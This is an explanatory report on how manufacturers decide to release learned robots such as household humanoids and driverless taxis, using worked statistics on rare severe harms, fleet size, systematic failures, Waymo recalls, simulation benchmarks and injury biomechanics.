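# Rare severe harms in release decisions for learned robots

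## Learned robots, severe events and the decision to release

A learned robot is a physical machine whose behaviour comes largely from a model trained on data, whereas older robots follow movements specified by an engineer. Driverless taxis are learned robots, as are most of the humanoid robots that companies want to place in warehouses and homes. Before such a machine operates among people, someone has to decide to allow it, usually the manufacturer, sometimes together with a regulator or a customer's safety staff. This decision, called the release, covers a given version of the hardware and software under stated conditions.

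Deciding whether to release a learned robot is hard because the worst outcomes are rare. A robot can do its job well in almost every trial and still, once in several million hours, cause a severe event, meaning one that kills or permanently injures someone.

### How a learned policy differs from programmed motion

Most industrial robots today follow a script or a human operator's remote control. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a typical case, an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An engineer specified the path, the speed and the conditions for stopping, so anyone can check the arm's behavior against that specification. If the arm leaves its path, either a part has failed or the program contains a mistake that a person can find.

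A learned policy is a trained model that turns sensor readings and instructions into robot movements. Helix, from the Californian company Figure, has two parts that run at different speeds. The slower part works on the high-level goal, such as folding a towel, and passes a compressed numerical description of it to the faster part. According to Figure's *Helix*, the faster part turns that description into continuous movements 200 times a second. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe the rise of a related design, the vision-language-action model, which chooses a movement much as a chatbot chooses its next fragment of text. In both designs, no one wrote the rule that leads from a camera image to a movement. Training adjusted the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fitted the examples, and whatever rule there is lies in those parameters.

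Developers therefore change the behaviour by changing the data. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes how the company taught Helix, which already handled parcels, to fold laundry by adding a dataset, without changing the model's architecture or training settings. This method is quick and powerful, but it leaves the safety engineer without a complete specification. The engineer has a dataset, a network and a record of trials, but no document that specifies what the robot will do if a cat is asleep on the towel. Perlo and colleagues imagine an accident of this sort, in which a humanoid sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because nothing in its training led it to treat the tilt as a danger.

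Small changes in input can also affect a learned robot's movement unpredictably. A scripted machine usually depends on a few signals that its designer chose, such as whether a gate is open or shut. A camera image holds hundreds of thousands of values or more, and training establishes the right response only for inputs close to the training examples. Low sun through a window, or a child in a dinosaur costume, may leave the movement unchanged or alter it completely, and the designer cannot tell which by inspecting the model's parameters.

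There is little good data on how often this happens in homes. The closest evidence is on how well robots do chores. Rivière and Denain report that one company's robots folded T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. They found no tests of some ordinary variations in kitchen work, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that in Figure's own trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, the robots completed 56% of the household tasks, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. These rates don't directly measure injury, since a robot can fail to make a bed without hurting anyone, or make it and still step on someone's foot. But they show that a robot's behaviour depends strongly on its training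 data and surroundings, so a clean record in one set of homes may not hold in others.

Manufacturers accept this because scripts do not work in a home, where a family buys new pans and moves the sofa. Scripts work in a factory because the owner can arrange the building around the robot and keep it that way.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers had a vocabulary for dangerous machines long before learned policies existed, and it carries over without much change.

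| Term | Meaning | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something that could cause harm | A heavy robot that stands on two legs and can topple |
| Harm | Injury or damage to a person's health | A child's wrist breaks under the falling robot |
| Severity | How bad the injury is if the harm occurs | Low for a bruise from the robot's elbow, high for a fractured skull |
| Exposure | How often, or for how long, people are in a situation where the hazard could hurt them | A toddler plays within falling distance of the robot for 40 minutes a day |
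| Controllability | The chance that the person at risk, or someone else, can still avoid the harm once the hazard has arisen | An adult sees the robot sway and steps back; a crawling baby cannot |
| Risk | The likelihood of harm combined with its severity | A weekly stubbed toe and a very unlikely death are both risks, of different kinds |
| Residual risk | The risk left after all protective measures are in place | The maker slows the robot and bars it from the nursery, but it can still fall in the hallway |

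Machinery standards use the term "possibility of avoidance" for controllability. Both machinery and car standards use ratings of this kind to set a safety-integrity level, which is a grade of how dependable a protective function must be.

Severity, exposure and controllability, the three ratings in the middle of the table, can vary independently. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes a hypothetical home robot that misreads a child's movement, extends an arm and cuts the child's face badly enough to need stitches. That injury is probably not a severe event, but the same policy error and nearly the same arm motion would have caused one if the hand had landed a few centimetres higher and destroyed an eye. Severity can therefore depend on details that the robot's designers do not control. Exposure is easier to influence. Rivière and Denain point out that a household robot could be five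 times slower than a person and still be as valuable if it works while the owner is out. A robot alone in a flat also cannot fall on anyone. Controllability depends heavily on who is in the room, and is lowest for infants, people asleep and anyone too frail to move quickly.

Some risk remains in any machine strong enough to be useful, whatever safety measures are taken. The decision to release it therefore depends on an acceptance criterion, a condition set in advance that this residual risk, or the evidence about it, must meet.

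### What a release settles

Agility Robotics, the Oregon company that makes the humanoid Digit, says in *Built for the Real World* that it began its safety work with three questions: "safe for what? For where? And for whom?" These are a good start on what a release has to specify, along with the version and the number of units.

The version matters because a retrained policy can behave differently in a body that looks the same, so evidence from the old policy only partly applies to the new one. The Mondaq article describes Figure's third humanoid, the Figure 03, as learning in real time. If that is right, a robot in someone's home could come to behave differently from the one the manufacturer assessed, and the release would need to include a limit on how much it may change.

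The remaining choices can be made separately, as Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, did in Tampa. It chose where to operate when it gradually opened driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. About three months later, in December, it made a choice about who could ride. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* lists Tampa among the cities where passengers aged 13 to 17 may now ride if their account is linked to a parent's or guardian's.

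The size of the fleet also matters. According to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026. If nothing else changes, doubling a fleet doubles the number of people it can be expected to hurt, even though the danger per hour of driving stays the same.

A company can also release a robot with restrictions on its use. The NEO, a household humanoid from the US company 1X, is initially blocked from cooking, and its owner can mark rooms it must not enter, according to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

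### What companies are releasing in late 2026

Driverless taxis have operated near the public far more than other learned robots. By June 2026 Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, that is about 18 million robot-hours (one robot operating for one hour). Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death over that distance than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which leaves about three. Waymo compiles the figures itself, from crash reports that a federal regulator requires and from police records. Its category is also wider than the severe event as defined here, because it includes every injury that the police record as incapacitating, and some of those heal. Still, Waymo's cars have driven far enough for the company to measure such a rate, which no maker of humanoids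 can yet do.

Agility unveiled its fifth-generation humanoid, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026, and expects early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. Earlier models had to work behind physical barriers. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* presents Digit 5 as the company's first humanoid for work close to people without barriers, with a safety controller separate from the system that runs the robot's tasks. The robot is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg. Digit 4 has logged more than 65,000 hours, but because it worked behind barriers, those hours provide little evidence about what happens when a person stands next to the robot. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar robots on wheels and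 a bigger risk near people. A legged robot has to keep balancing, so switching it off is not automatically safe. One earlier Digit fell over when it lost communication with its external safety controller.

Agility believes that robots will reach homes by way of industry, but other companies are going straight to homes. 1X offers the NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, and is already producing it at a factory in California. The robot is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit. smartmania.cz reports that it will at first do only basic chores by itself. For other tasks, the owner can book a session in which a company employee steers the robot remotely using a virtual-reality headset. At an early press trial, it almost fell while closing a dishwasher with a person steering it. The Chinese company Unitree has begun shipping a cheaper model, the R1, at $4,900, and Figure started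 testing its robot in homes in late 2025, according to Mondaq. The Mondaq author finds no coherent set of US rules for any of these machines.

Few humanoid robots are in actual use. Market Business News treats 1X's delivery dates as plans, not as evidence of widespread use. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) relays an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that only the low thousands are really working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. This is one executive's estimate, reported second-hand, so it is useful for little more than the order of magnitude.

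### A household fleet as a worked example

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to release 5,000 household robots. Each walks on two legs, weighs 60 kg and runs for 1,000 hours a year, a little under three hours a day, in a home of three people. The fleet then accumulates

5,000 robots × 1,000 hours = 5 million robot-hours a year,

with 15,000 people living around it. The severe event is that the robot falls on a small child or strikes the child's head. Such an accident might leave the child permanently injured and alive, but to keep the arithmetic simple the example counts each severe event as a death.

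Before the release the manufacturer runs 100 robots day and night for a year:

100 robots × 24 hours × 365 days = 876,000 robot-hours.

No severe event occurs in that time.

The manufacturer and these figures are invented, though the figures are not outlandish. A mass of 60 kg lies between the NEO's 30 kg and Digit 5's 129 kg. A fleet of 5,000 would be about as large as, or larger than, Zhou's estimate of all working humanoids. The test programme is long by industry standards, at more than thirteen times the hours that Digit 4 logged in nearly three years of commercial work. Once in people's homes, the fleet will exceed the test programme's hours in about nine weeks.

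## Why a rare severe harm can decide a release

The manufacturer in the worked example has tested 100 robots for a year. The robots occasionally bruised people but did not kill or permanently injure anyone. To judge whether the fleet is fit for release, the manufacturer has to weigh the bruises it counted against deaths that have not happened yet.

### Adding up bruises and deaths

US transport officials face a similar problem when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They count each injury as a fraction of a death. The fractions below come from *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), published by the agency that regulates trucks and buses. The levels come from a medical scale that grades people by their worst injury.

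| Injury level | Fraction of a death |
|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 |
| Moderate | 0.047 |
| Serious | 0.105 |
| Severe | 0.266 |
| Critical | 0.593 |
| Fatal | 1 |

"Severe" on this scale is one grade of injury, whereas a severe event in the worked example is any death or permanent injury. Officials multiply the fraction by the value of a statistical life, which is the dollar benefit they count for each death a measure prevents. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts that value at $14.2 million, so preventing a minor injury is worth about $42,600. The fractions alone are enough to compare harms with each other.

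With these weights, the harm to expect from a fleet in a year, in death-equivalents, is

robot-hours × (rate of bruises × weight of a bruise + rate of severe events × weight of a severe event),

with a further term for any other class of injury. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define residual risk in much the same way, as an average over all the scenarios a robot may meet. In their simplest version an unsafe scenario scores 1 and a safe one 0. The sum above replaces those scores with injury fractions.

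Suppose the robots bruise someone once in 10,000 robot-hours. Over the fleet's 5 million robot-hours a year, that makes 500 bruises, or 500 × 0.003 = 1.5 death-equivalents. The manufacturer can trust this figure fairly well, because the test year would have produced about 88 bruises at that rate. With a count that size, chance variation means the estimate could range from roughly 1.2 to 1.9 death-equivalents.

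The severe term is much less certain. There were no severe events in 876,000 robot-hours, so dividing 3 by those hours gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still consistent with the results. This is about 3.4 severe events per million robot-hours, or about 17 a year across the fleet. Each counts as one death, so the severe term could be as high as 17 death-equivalents, against at most 1.9 for the bruises.

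The 17 is an upper bound, not a forecast. The true number may be far lower, and the engineers may have good reasons to think so, but they cannot establish that from the test year alone. A second clean year would only halve the bound. When an event is very rare, most of the data contain little information about it, a problem that He and colleagues call the curse of rarity. The severe term dominates here because a test programme of this size cannot shrink it any further.

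If the manufacturer knew that the true severe rate was 1 in 100 million robot-hours, it would expect the fleet to cause 0.05 severe events a year. The bruises would then outweigh the severe harm by 30 to 1, and the best use of the safety budget might be to soften the robots' elbows. Severe harm outweighs the bruises only if the rate is above about one severe event in 3.3 million robot-hours. To show by testing alone that the rate is below that point, the manufacturer would need about 10 million robot-hours without a severe event, more than 11 times what it has.

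The comparison also depends on how injuries are weighted against deaths. For road-safety grants, the US Department of Transportation's *Safe Streets and Roads for All Implementation Grant Project Area Crash Data* (2026) equates one death with 10.5 incapacitating injuries. If all 17 events were incapacitating injuries, they would add up to 1.6 death-equivalents, about the same as the bruises. That weight is probably too low for permanent injuries, since the police category of incapacitating injuries includes some that heal. Weighted as critical injuries on the medical scale, the 17 events would add up to about 10 death-equivalents.

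The US regulator of household products drafted guidance that would have valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but withdrew it in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The acceptance criterion should specify whether severe harm gets extra weight on top of such valuations.

### From a fall to a severe event

The manufacturer has no severe events to count, but it can count falls. For a fall to become a severe event, someone has to be within reach of the robot and fail to get clear. So

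severe rate = hazard rate × chance that someone is within reach × chance of failing to avoid harm.

Suppose that a robot falls once in 100,000 robot-hours and that someone is within reach in 10% of the falls. An alert adult might fail to get clear 5% of the time, which gives

1/100,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 severe events in 100 million robot-hours.

A crawling baby might fail 90% of the time. The result is then 9 in 10 million robot-hours, 18 times more. In both cases the fleet has 50 falls a year, five of them near someone. If those people are all alert adults, the fleet causes one severe event every four years. If they are all babies, it causes four or five every year. (The calculation treats every failure to get clear as a severe event, which overstates the harm, since some of these people would only be bruised.)

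The robot and its policy are the same in both cases. When a fleet operates around a mix of people, a small group of them can suffer most of the harm. If one in ten of the people within reach of the robots is a baby and the rest are alert adults, the babies suffer two thirds of the severe events.

At the assumed rate, the 100 robots would fall about nine times during the test year, so the manufacturer would learn something about falls. But if the only people nearby were alert adult employees, there would be about a 96% chance of no severe event that year, even with a robot that would go on to injure several babies a year.

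The multiplication is valid only if the manufacturer estimates each chance for the moments when the robot falls. A toddler who hangs on the robot's arm, for example, may cause a fall and would be within reach when it happens. If people are near the robot for 10% of the day but someone is within reach in 50% of falls, the rate of severe harm is five times what the manufacturer would calculate from the 10% figure.

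The machine itself can sometimes help avoid harm. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under six before it hit the child, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The child had minor injuries, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that two federal agencies have opened investigations.

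A walking robot has no equally simple response, since it may fall if it stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in learned robots, adds that stopping immediately can also be dangerous when a robot is carrying a load or touching someone. If the household robot is already toppling, cutting its power may not protect the baby.

### What fleet size does to a small rate

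Expected harm grows with the size of the fleet, so even a very small hourly rate of severe events can add up. The table is based on three assumptions: one severe event occurs per 10 million robot-hours, each robot runs 1,000 hours a year, and events are independent.

| Robots | Robot-hours a year | Expected severe events a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
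| 5,000 | 5 million | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50,000 | 50 million | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 100 | practically 100% |

At this rate, a household has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe event each year, which some families might accept. A company with a million such robots should expect about two a week.

Driverless taxis already make so many trips that even rare faults can occur regularly. In May 2026 Waymo said it provided over half a million trips a week, so a fault that appears on one trip in a million would occur about every two weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road.

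The benefits also grow with the fleet, which might suggest that only the rate of severe harm should matter. This is a good argument for driverless taxis. Each trip replaces one by a human driver, so if the taxi drives more safely, a larger fleet prevents more crashes than it causes. The argument is weaker for the household robot, because chores like folding laundry very rarely cause deaths when people do them. The robot has little existing harm to prevent, so nearly every severe event it causes adds to the total.

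### The same policy in every robot

At one severe event in 10 million robot-hours, the fleet of 5,000 robots averages 0.5 severe events a year. If the events are independent, about 61% of years pass without one, 30% have one and 9% have two or more. A 1% chance each year of a fault that causes 50 severe events within days, with no severe events otherwise, gives the same average (0.01 × 50 = 0.5). If the events were independent, a year with 50 of them would be practically impossible.

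The second pattern is plausible because all 5,000 robots run copies of one learned policy. An overnight update could make every robot misjudge the height of a child's head. A new toy that the policy handles badly could soon be in thousands of homes. Engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning that it originates in design or training and recurs whenever its trigger does. A worn gearbox is usually a random hardware failure, and gives the manufacturer little evidence about other robots.

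A single software fault can affect a whole fleet, as Waymo's recall in 2026 shows. That spring, its cars could recognise standing water on a faster road and slow down, but still drive into it. An empty car did this in San Antonio on 20 April. Regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

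Closed freeway lanes have caused more persistent trouble. Motor1 reports at least 13 entries into closed freeway zones before a recall in June, seven in San Francisco and six in Phoenix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 more incidents in 40 days that autumn, three of them on one day, and describes a recall that appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488. In one case, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three cars entered the same active construction closure near Burlingame. Waymo says that the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but several cars made the same mistake at the same place, which would be very unlikely if the incidents were independent.

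*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides a smaller example from a research fleet of 96 robots. It records 19 incidents that began with a computing or network fault, spread over 18 robots, and nine hardware incidents on only six robots. These faults interrupted work and are not evidence about injuries, but they fit the expectation that hardware faults are confined to particular machines while computing and network faults affect more of the fleet.

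Adding backups does not help much if the backups share the fault. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a formula for this, for a fleet of repair robots in space:

availability of the fleet ≈ (1 − q) × A,

where q is the chance of a failure common to all the robots and A is the availability if they fail independently. With A at 99.95% and q at only 1 in 1,000, the common failure causes about twice as much lost availability as all the independent failures together. Extra robots raise A but leave q where it was.

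Training a second policy to check the first may not let a household robot manufacturer avoid this, because the two could fail in the same situations. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined about 650 partly correct programs written by language models. Many looked diverse because they failed on different tests, but they often had the same underlying faults. This is only suggestive, since programs are not robot policies. Still, the manufacturer would need evidence that its two policies fail independently before multiplying their failure rates.

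Shared software also helps, because the company can correct every robot at once. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood, which was easy because it owns the cars. If the 50 severe events in the example were spread evenly over five days, halting the fleet at the end of the first day would limit them to ten. This works only if someone recognises the first accidents as a pattern within hours and the robots can be halted safely.

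### Why average task success hides the problem

Developers usually report how many tasks their robots complete. Suppose each household robot attempts four tasks an hour and succeeds at 95% of them. The fleet then attempts 20 million tasks a year and fails at a million, mostly by leaving a bed unmade or a sock on the floor. Even 17 severe events would change the success rate by less than 0.0001 percentage points. They might not count as failures at all, since a robot that knocks a child down while doing the laundry can still complete the task.

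In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how well success predicts safety by running seven robot policies through simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. They checked each run throughout for violations of safety rules, such as the rule to keep a stable grip on an object until releasing it. They divided the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, so that a policy would not look worse just for doing more.

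More successful policies broke fewer rules on the tabletop tasks but tended to break more on the more complex kitchen tasks. The kitchen comparison included only five policies, so that tendency could be chance. When the task was plating or serving food, successful runs broke a rule about 10% of the time, compared with about 6% for all runs. Most of these violations would hurt nobody, and all happened in a simulator. They are evidence that success does not guarantee safety, but they do not show how often a robot would injure someone.

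Choosing between policies by their average score can favour the more dangerous one. In one instance of a picking task in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), risk-seeking policies earned a higher average score, with more variation between runs. The average of the worst 20% of runs, which the paper also examines, is a better guide to bad outcomes, but an event that happens once in 10 million robot-hours will hardly affect that figure either.

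A good average can also hide a specific danger in a system that is safer overall. Waymo reports a low rate of serious crashes, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. CBS News reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The department acted without first establishing how often workers could get out of the way. It still allowed Waymo to operate on surface streets.

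Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, doubts the outcome would have been very bad, because the cars are good at not hitting things, but he supports the pause until Waymo has solved the problem. That seems right, since a record built mostly on ordinary roads is weak evidence of how the cars would behave in a closed lane full of workers.

### What irreversibility adds

Death and the loss of an eye are permanent, unlike a bruise. The injury fractions already reflect much of this difference because they are based on lost quality of life, and a permanent injury causes a greater loss. Multiplying the severe term again because the harm is permanent would risk counting it twice.

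Because severe harms are irreversible, a manufacturer is limited in what it can learn about them by trial and error. If its robot bruises people, the manufacturer can count the bruises, reduce the force of the robot's arms and see whether the number falls. It can't safely learn about deaths this way, because the first useful observation would be a death it wanted to prevent. A delay is usually reversible, since the manufacturer can sell the robots next year instead. So when the rate of severe harm is very uncertain and the manufacturer can gather more evidence, there is a good case for waiting.

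The case for delaying a release over a rare severe harm is weaker if people are hurt during the delay. If Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, keeping them off the road until they were flawless would have left more people dead or disabled, and those harms would have been just as permanent. If the household robot were delayed, most buyers would have to do their own laundry for another year, but the delay might be much worse for an owner who cannot get out of bed without help.

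## Finding the severe events and rating them

The manufacturer cannot weigh severe harm against the drawbacks of delaying release until it knows which severe events its robot could cause. No severe event occurred in the test year, so the engineers have to identify possible ones and rate each for severity, exposure and controllability.

### The search

The search starts with a list of the people who may be near the robot. In the worked example, these are the three members of each household, plus visiting grandchildren, a carer, and a guest asleep on the sofa. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a safety claim specify the intended users, the task, the environment, the kinds of contact allowed and any assumptions about user training. In a home, the manufacturer can assume almost no user training.

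The engineers then list what the robot could do to each person. It could fall on them, strike them, crush their hand or head against a wall, drop something, burn them, or hand them something dangerous. Listing these harms separately helps, because limits on blunt force don't cover trapping, blades, heat or chemicals.

Engineers can trace a severe event forwards from a fault or backwards from the harm. Working forwards, they might start with a knee motor that loses power while the robot is on one leg. The robot falls, and a child is beside it. Working backwards, they start with the child's fractured skull and ask what could have caused it. The robot may have fallen, swung its arm or dropped a pan, or the child may have pulled the robot over.

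Working backwards is especially useful for a learned policy because many of its dangerous actions involve no malfunction. A robot that hands a toddler a kitchen knife may have working motors and cameras. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. The first covers malfunctions, but also functions that work as designed but are not good enough, gaps in the specification, and foreseeable misuse.

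Once the engineers have a list, they rate each item by the worst outcome that could plausibly follow, whatever happened in the test. Waymo's tenth criterion applies this rule to software bugs found on the road or in simulation. If a test robot stumbles and falls in an empty hallway, the manufacturer would rate the fall as if a baby had been crawling there. The rule is difficult to apply because engineers must decide what counts as plausible. Almost any fault could kill someone in some chain of events, and if every item gets the top rating, the ratings don't help engineers decide what to fix first. Waymo also considers each bug's root cause, its effect on the rest of the system and whether it is new, which helps with ranking.

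The ninth criterion concerns situations with a high potential for injury. Waymo assesses how many of the foreseeable situations it has covered, how its cars are predicted to behave in them, and how confident it can be that few remain unknown. That confidence depends partly on how quickly new situations are still turning up. Favarò and colleagues treat it as a qualitative judgement and publish no targets, so outsiders cannot tell how strict Waymo is.

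A simple estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, can put a number on it:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events seen.

Suppose the test year produced 400 close calls that could have been severe. The engineers sort them into 60 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next close call is of a new kind is then about 12/400, or 3%. At the same hourly rate, the fleet would have about 2,300 close calls a year, and at first about one in 33 would be of a kind the manufacturer had never seen.

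This estimate assumes that customers' homes resemble the test sites. If no babies lived at the test sites, a low discovery rate provides no reassurance about accidents involving babies. The rate can also fall because the testers keep repeating the same tests.

### What simulated tests add to the search

Simulators let engineers try out dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Three benchmarks from 2026 look for different kinds of unsafe behaviour.

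*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs of 24 policies against eight kinds of limit: contact between the arm and furniture, contact between a held object and furniture, peak force, movement of other objects, tilting of a carried object, a slipping grip, joint torque, and collisions of the arm with itself. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but between 18% and 28% of their runs broke a limit. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke a limit.

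Most of these violations are probably trivial, since pushing a nearby object by more than 5 mm can count as one. The benchmark therefore also scores how far a run exceeds a limit. With a force limit of 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, and one of 400 newtons or more scores the maximum of 1. This separates slight violations from larger ones, but gives blows of 500 and 5,000 newtons the same score.

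*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a policy recognises that a task is dangerous. It pairs 51 risky scenarios with safe versions that need nearly the same movements. For example, a robot might put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the risky one. The researchers trained four policies on safe examples only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

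The same thing happened on a real robot arm, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous objects and a soft mannequin for the baby. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When told to hand the baby something dangerous, it did so in 82 of 100 trials. An incompetent policy can look safe because it fails before it does harm, for example by dropping the knife before reaching the child. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues also counted runs that came close to irreversible harm. In simulation, one policy completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached that point in 61%.

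Training on examples of refusal cut dangerous completions on the real arm to two in 500 trials (0.4%), with no loss on the safe tasks. After this training, none of the 100 trials of the baby scenario ended in a dangerous completion. That is a large improvement, but zero failures in 100 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%, and in simulation the remaining failures included handing dangerous objects to a baby.

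A developer might instead use a separate vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, to approve each instruction before the robot acts. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such models on 1,512 pairs of instructions. Both instructions in a pair refer to the same picture, but only one is dangerous. For example, lighting a candle on the coffee table may be fine, while lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. The researchers built the pairs by using a language model to infer an instruction and a harmless-looking scene from a given type of accident.

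On average, the 13 models in the main comparison approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught only 30.1% of the dangerous ones. They judged both instructions in a pair correctly 24.1% of the time. Most of the pictures were computer-generated. On a small set of real photographs, all 16 models together got 49.4% of pairs right. The models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

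*GuardianBench* also leaves out the rare severe events that matter most here. Experts rated each hazard's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, and the benchmark kept only hazards for which the product of the two ratings was at least 9. A hazard with the highest severity and lowest likelihood scores 5, so it would be excluded.

These benchmarks are useful for finding dangerous behaviour, but their percentages are not injury rates. The scenes in *SafeVLA-Bench* contain no people, and Fan and colleagues say that the limits it uses are not thresholds for certifying hardware. *GuardianBench* tests verdicts on still pictures, so it cannot show what a robot does once it is moving. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a walking robot falls on someone. The designers also chose the mix of tasks, and nobody knows how often each task would come up in a home.

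### How badly someone could be hurt

For contact between robots and people, engineers usually start from limits on force and pressure. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace the limits in the current standard for industrial robots largely to a University of Mainz study. The study measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain at 29 places on the body. The standard sets limits at least twice as high for impacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

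To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the standard treats tissue as a spring. At a force F, a spring of stiffness k stores an energy of F²/2k. When a robot part moving at speed v hits a body part that is free to move, the energy that goes into the tissue is

½ × (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H) × v²,

where m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass that each brings to the collision at the point of contact. The highest allowed speed is the one at which the two energies are equal. For an adult chest, with a brief limit of 280 newtons and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the energy limit is about 1.6 joules. If the robot's arm has an effective mass of 4 kg and the chest 40 kg, the arm may move at up to about 0.9 metres per second.

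The household robot's fall is much more energetic. Suppose the robot is 1.6 m tall and topples like a rigid pole from a lean of 10 degrees. A toddler stands 80 cm away, with their head 80 cm above the floor. The robot hits the head at about 2.6 metres per second with an effective mass of about 40 kg. If the head has a mass of 3 kg and can move freely, about 9 joules go into the impact. If a wall stops the head from recoiling, the figure is closer to 130 joules. These estimates are rough, because a real robot would buckle at the knees or try to catch itself.

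Both figures are far above 1.6 joules, but that limit marks the start of pain in an adult's chest. Exceeding it shows that the blow would hurt, without showing whether the child would be bruised or killed. Car-safety engineers use a different measure for this, the head injury criterion:

HIC = duration × (average acceleration)^2.5,

with time in seconds and acceleration in multiples of gravity. They calculate it over whichever stretch of the impact gives the highest value, usually up to 15 milliseconds. The measure goes back largely to experiments that struck the heads of cadavers against hard surfaces. Researchers now measure the acceleration in a crash-test dummy and use curves based on such experiments to estimate the chance of injury.

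US crash-test rules limit the head injury criterion to 700 for a dummy of an average man, 570 for a three-year-old and 390 for a one-year-old. A head acceleration averaging 80 times gravity for 10 milliseconds gives about 572, which is within the man's limit, just over the three-year-old's and far over the one-year-old's. The children's limits are uncertain because there are few cadaver data on children, so researchers scaled them mainly from adult results. The limits also cover old people poorly, since the adult dummy represents a healthy man of average size and doesn't account for brittle bones.

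The closest crash-dummy data on a robot come from Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*. They crashed a service robot into an adult and a child dummy at 3.1 metres per second. For the child, they estimated a 14% risk of serious head injury, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. The adult's main risk from the direct impact was a broken shin, at 33%. Slowing the robot below 1.5 metres per second brought the risks under 5%. That could still mean up to one such injury in 20 collisions, which is a lot for a fleet that regularly bumps into people.

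Both dummies also risked severe head injuries when they hit the ground. This second impact may explain how a small machine could badly hurt a frail person. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* describes an Arizona lawsuit which claims that a Starship delivery robot suddenly reversed on a university campus in September 2023, hit a 73-year-old parking attendant in the lower leg and knocked her down. She alleges permanent injuries, including a broken spine, according to World Journal's *遭送餐機器人撞傷 亞利桑納州婦人提告*.

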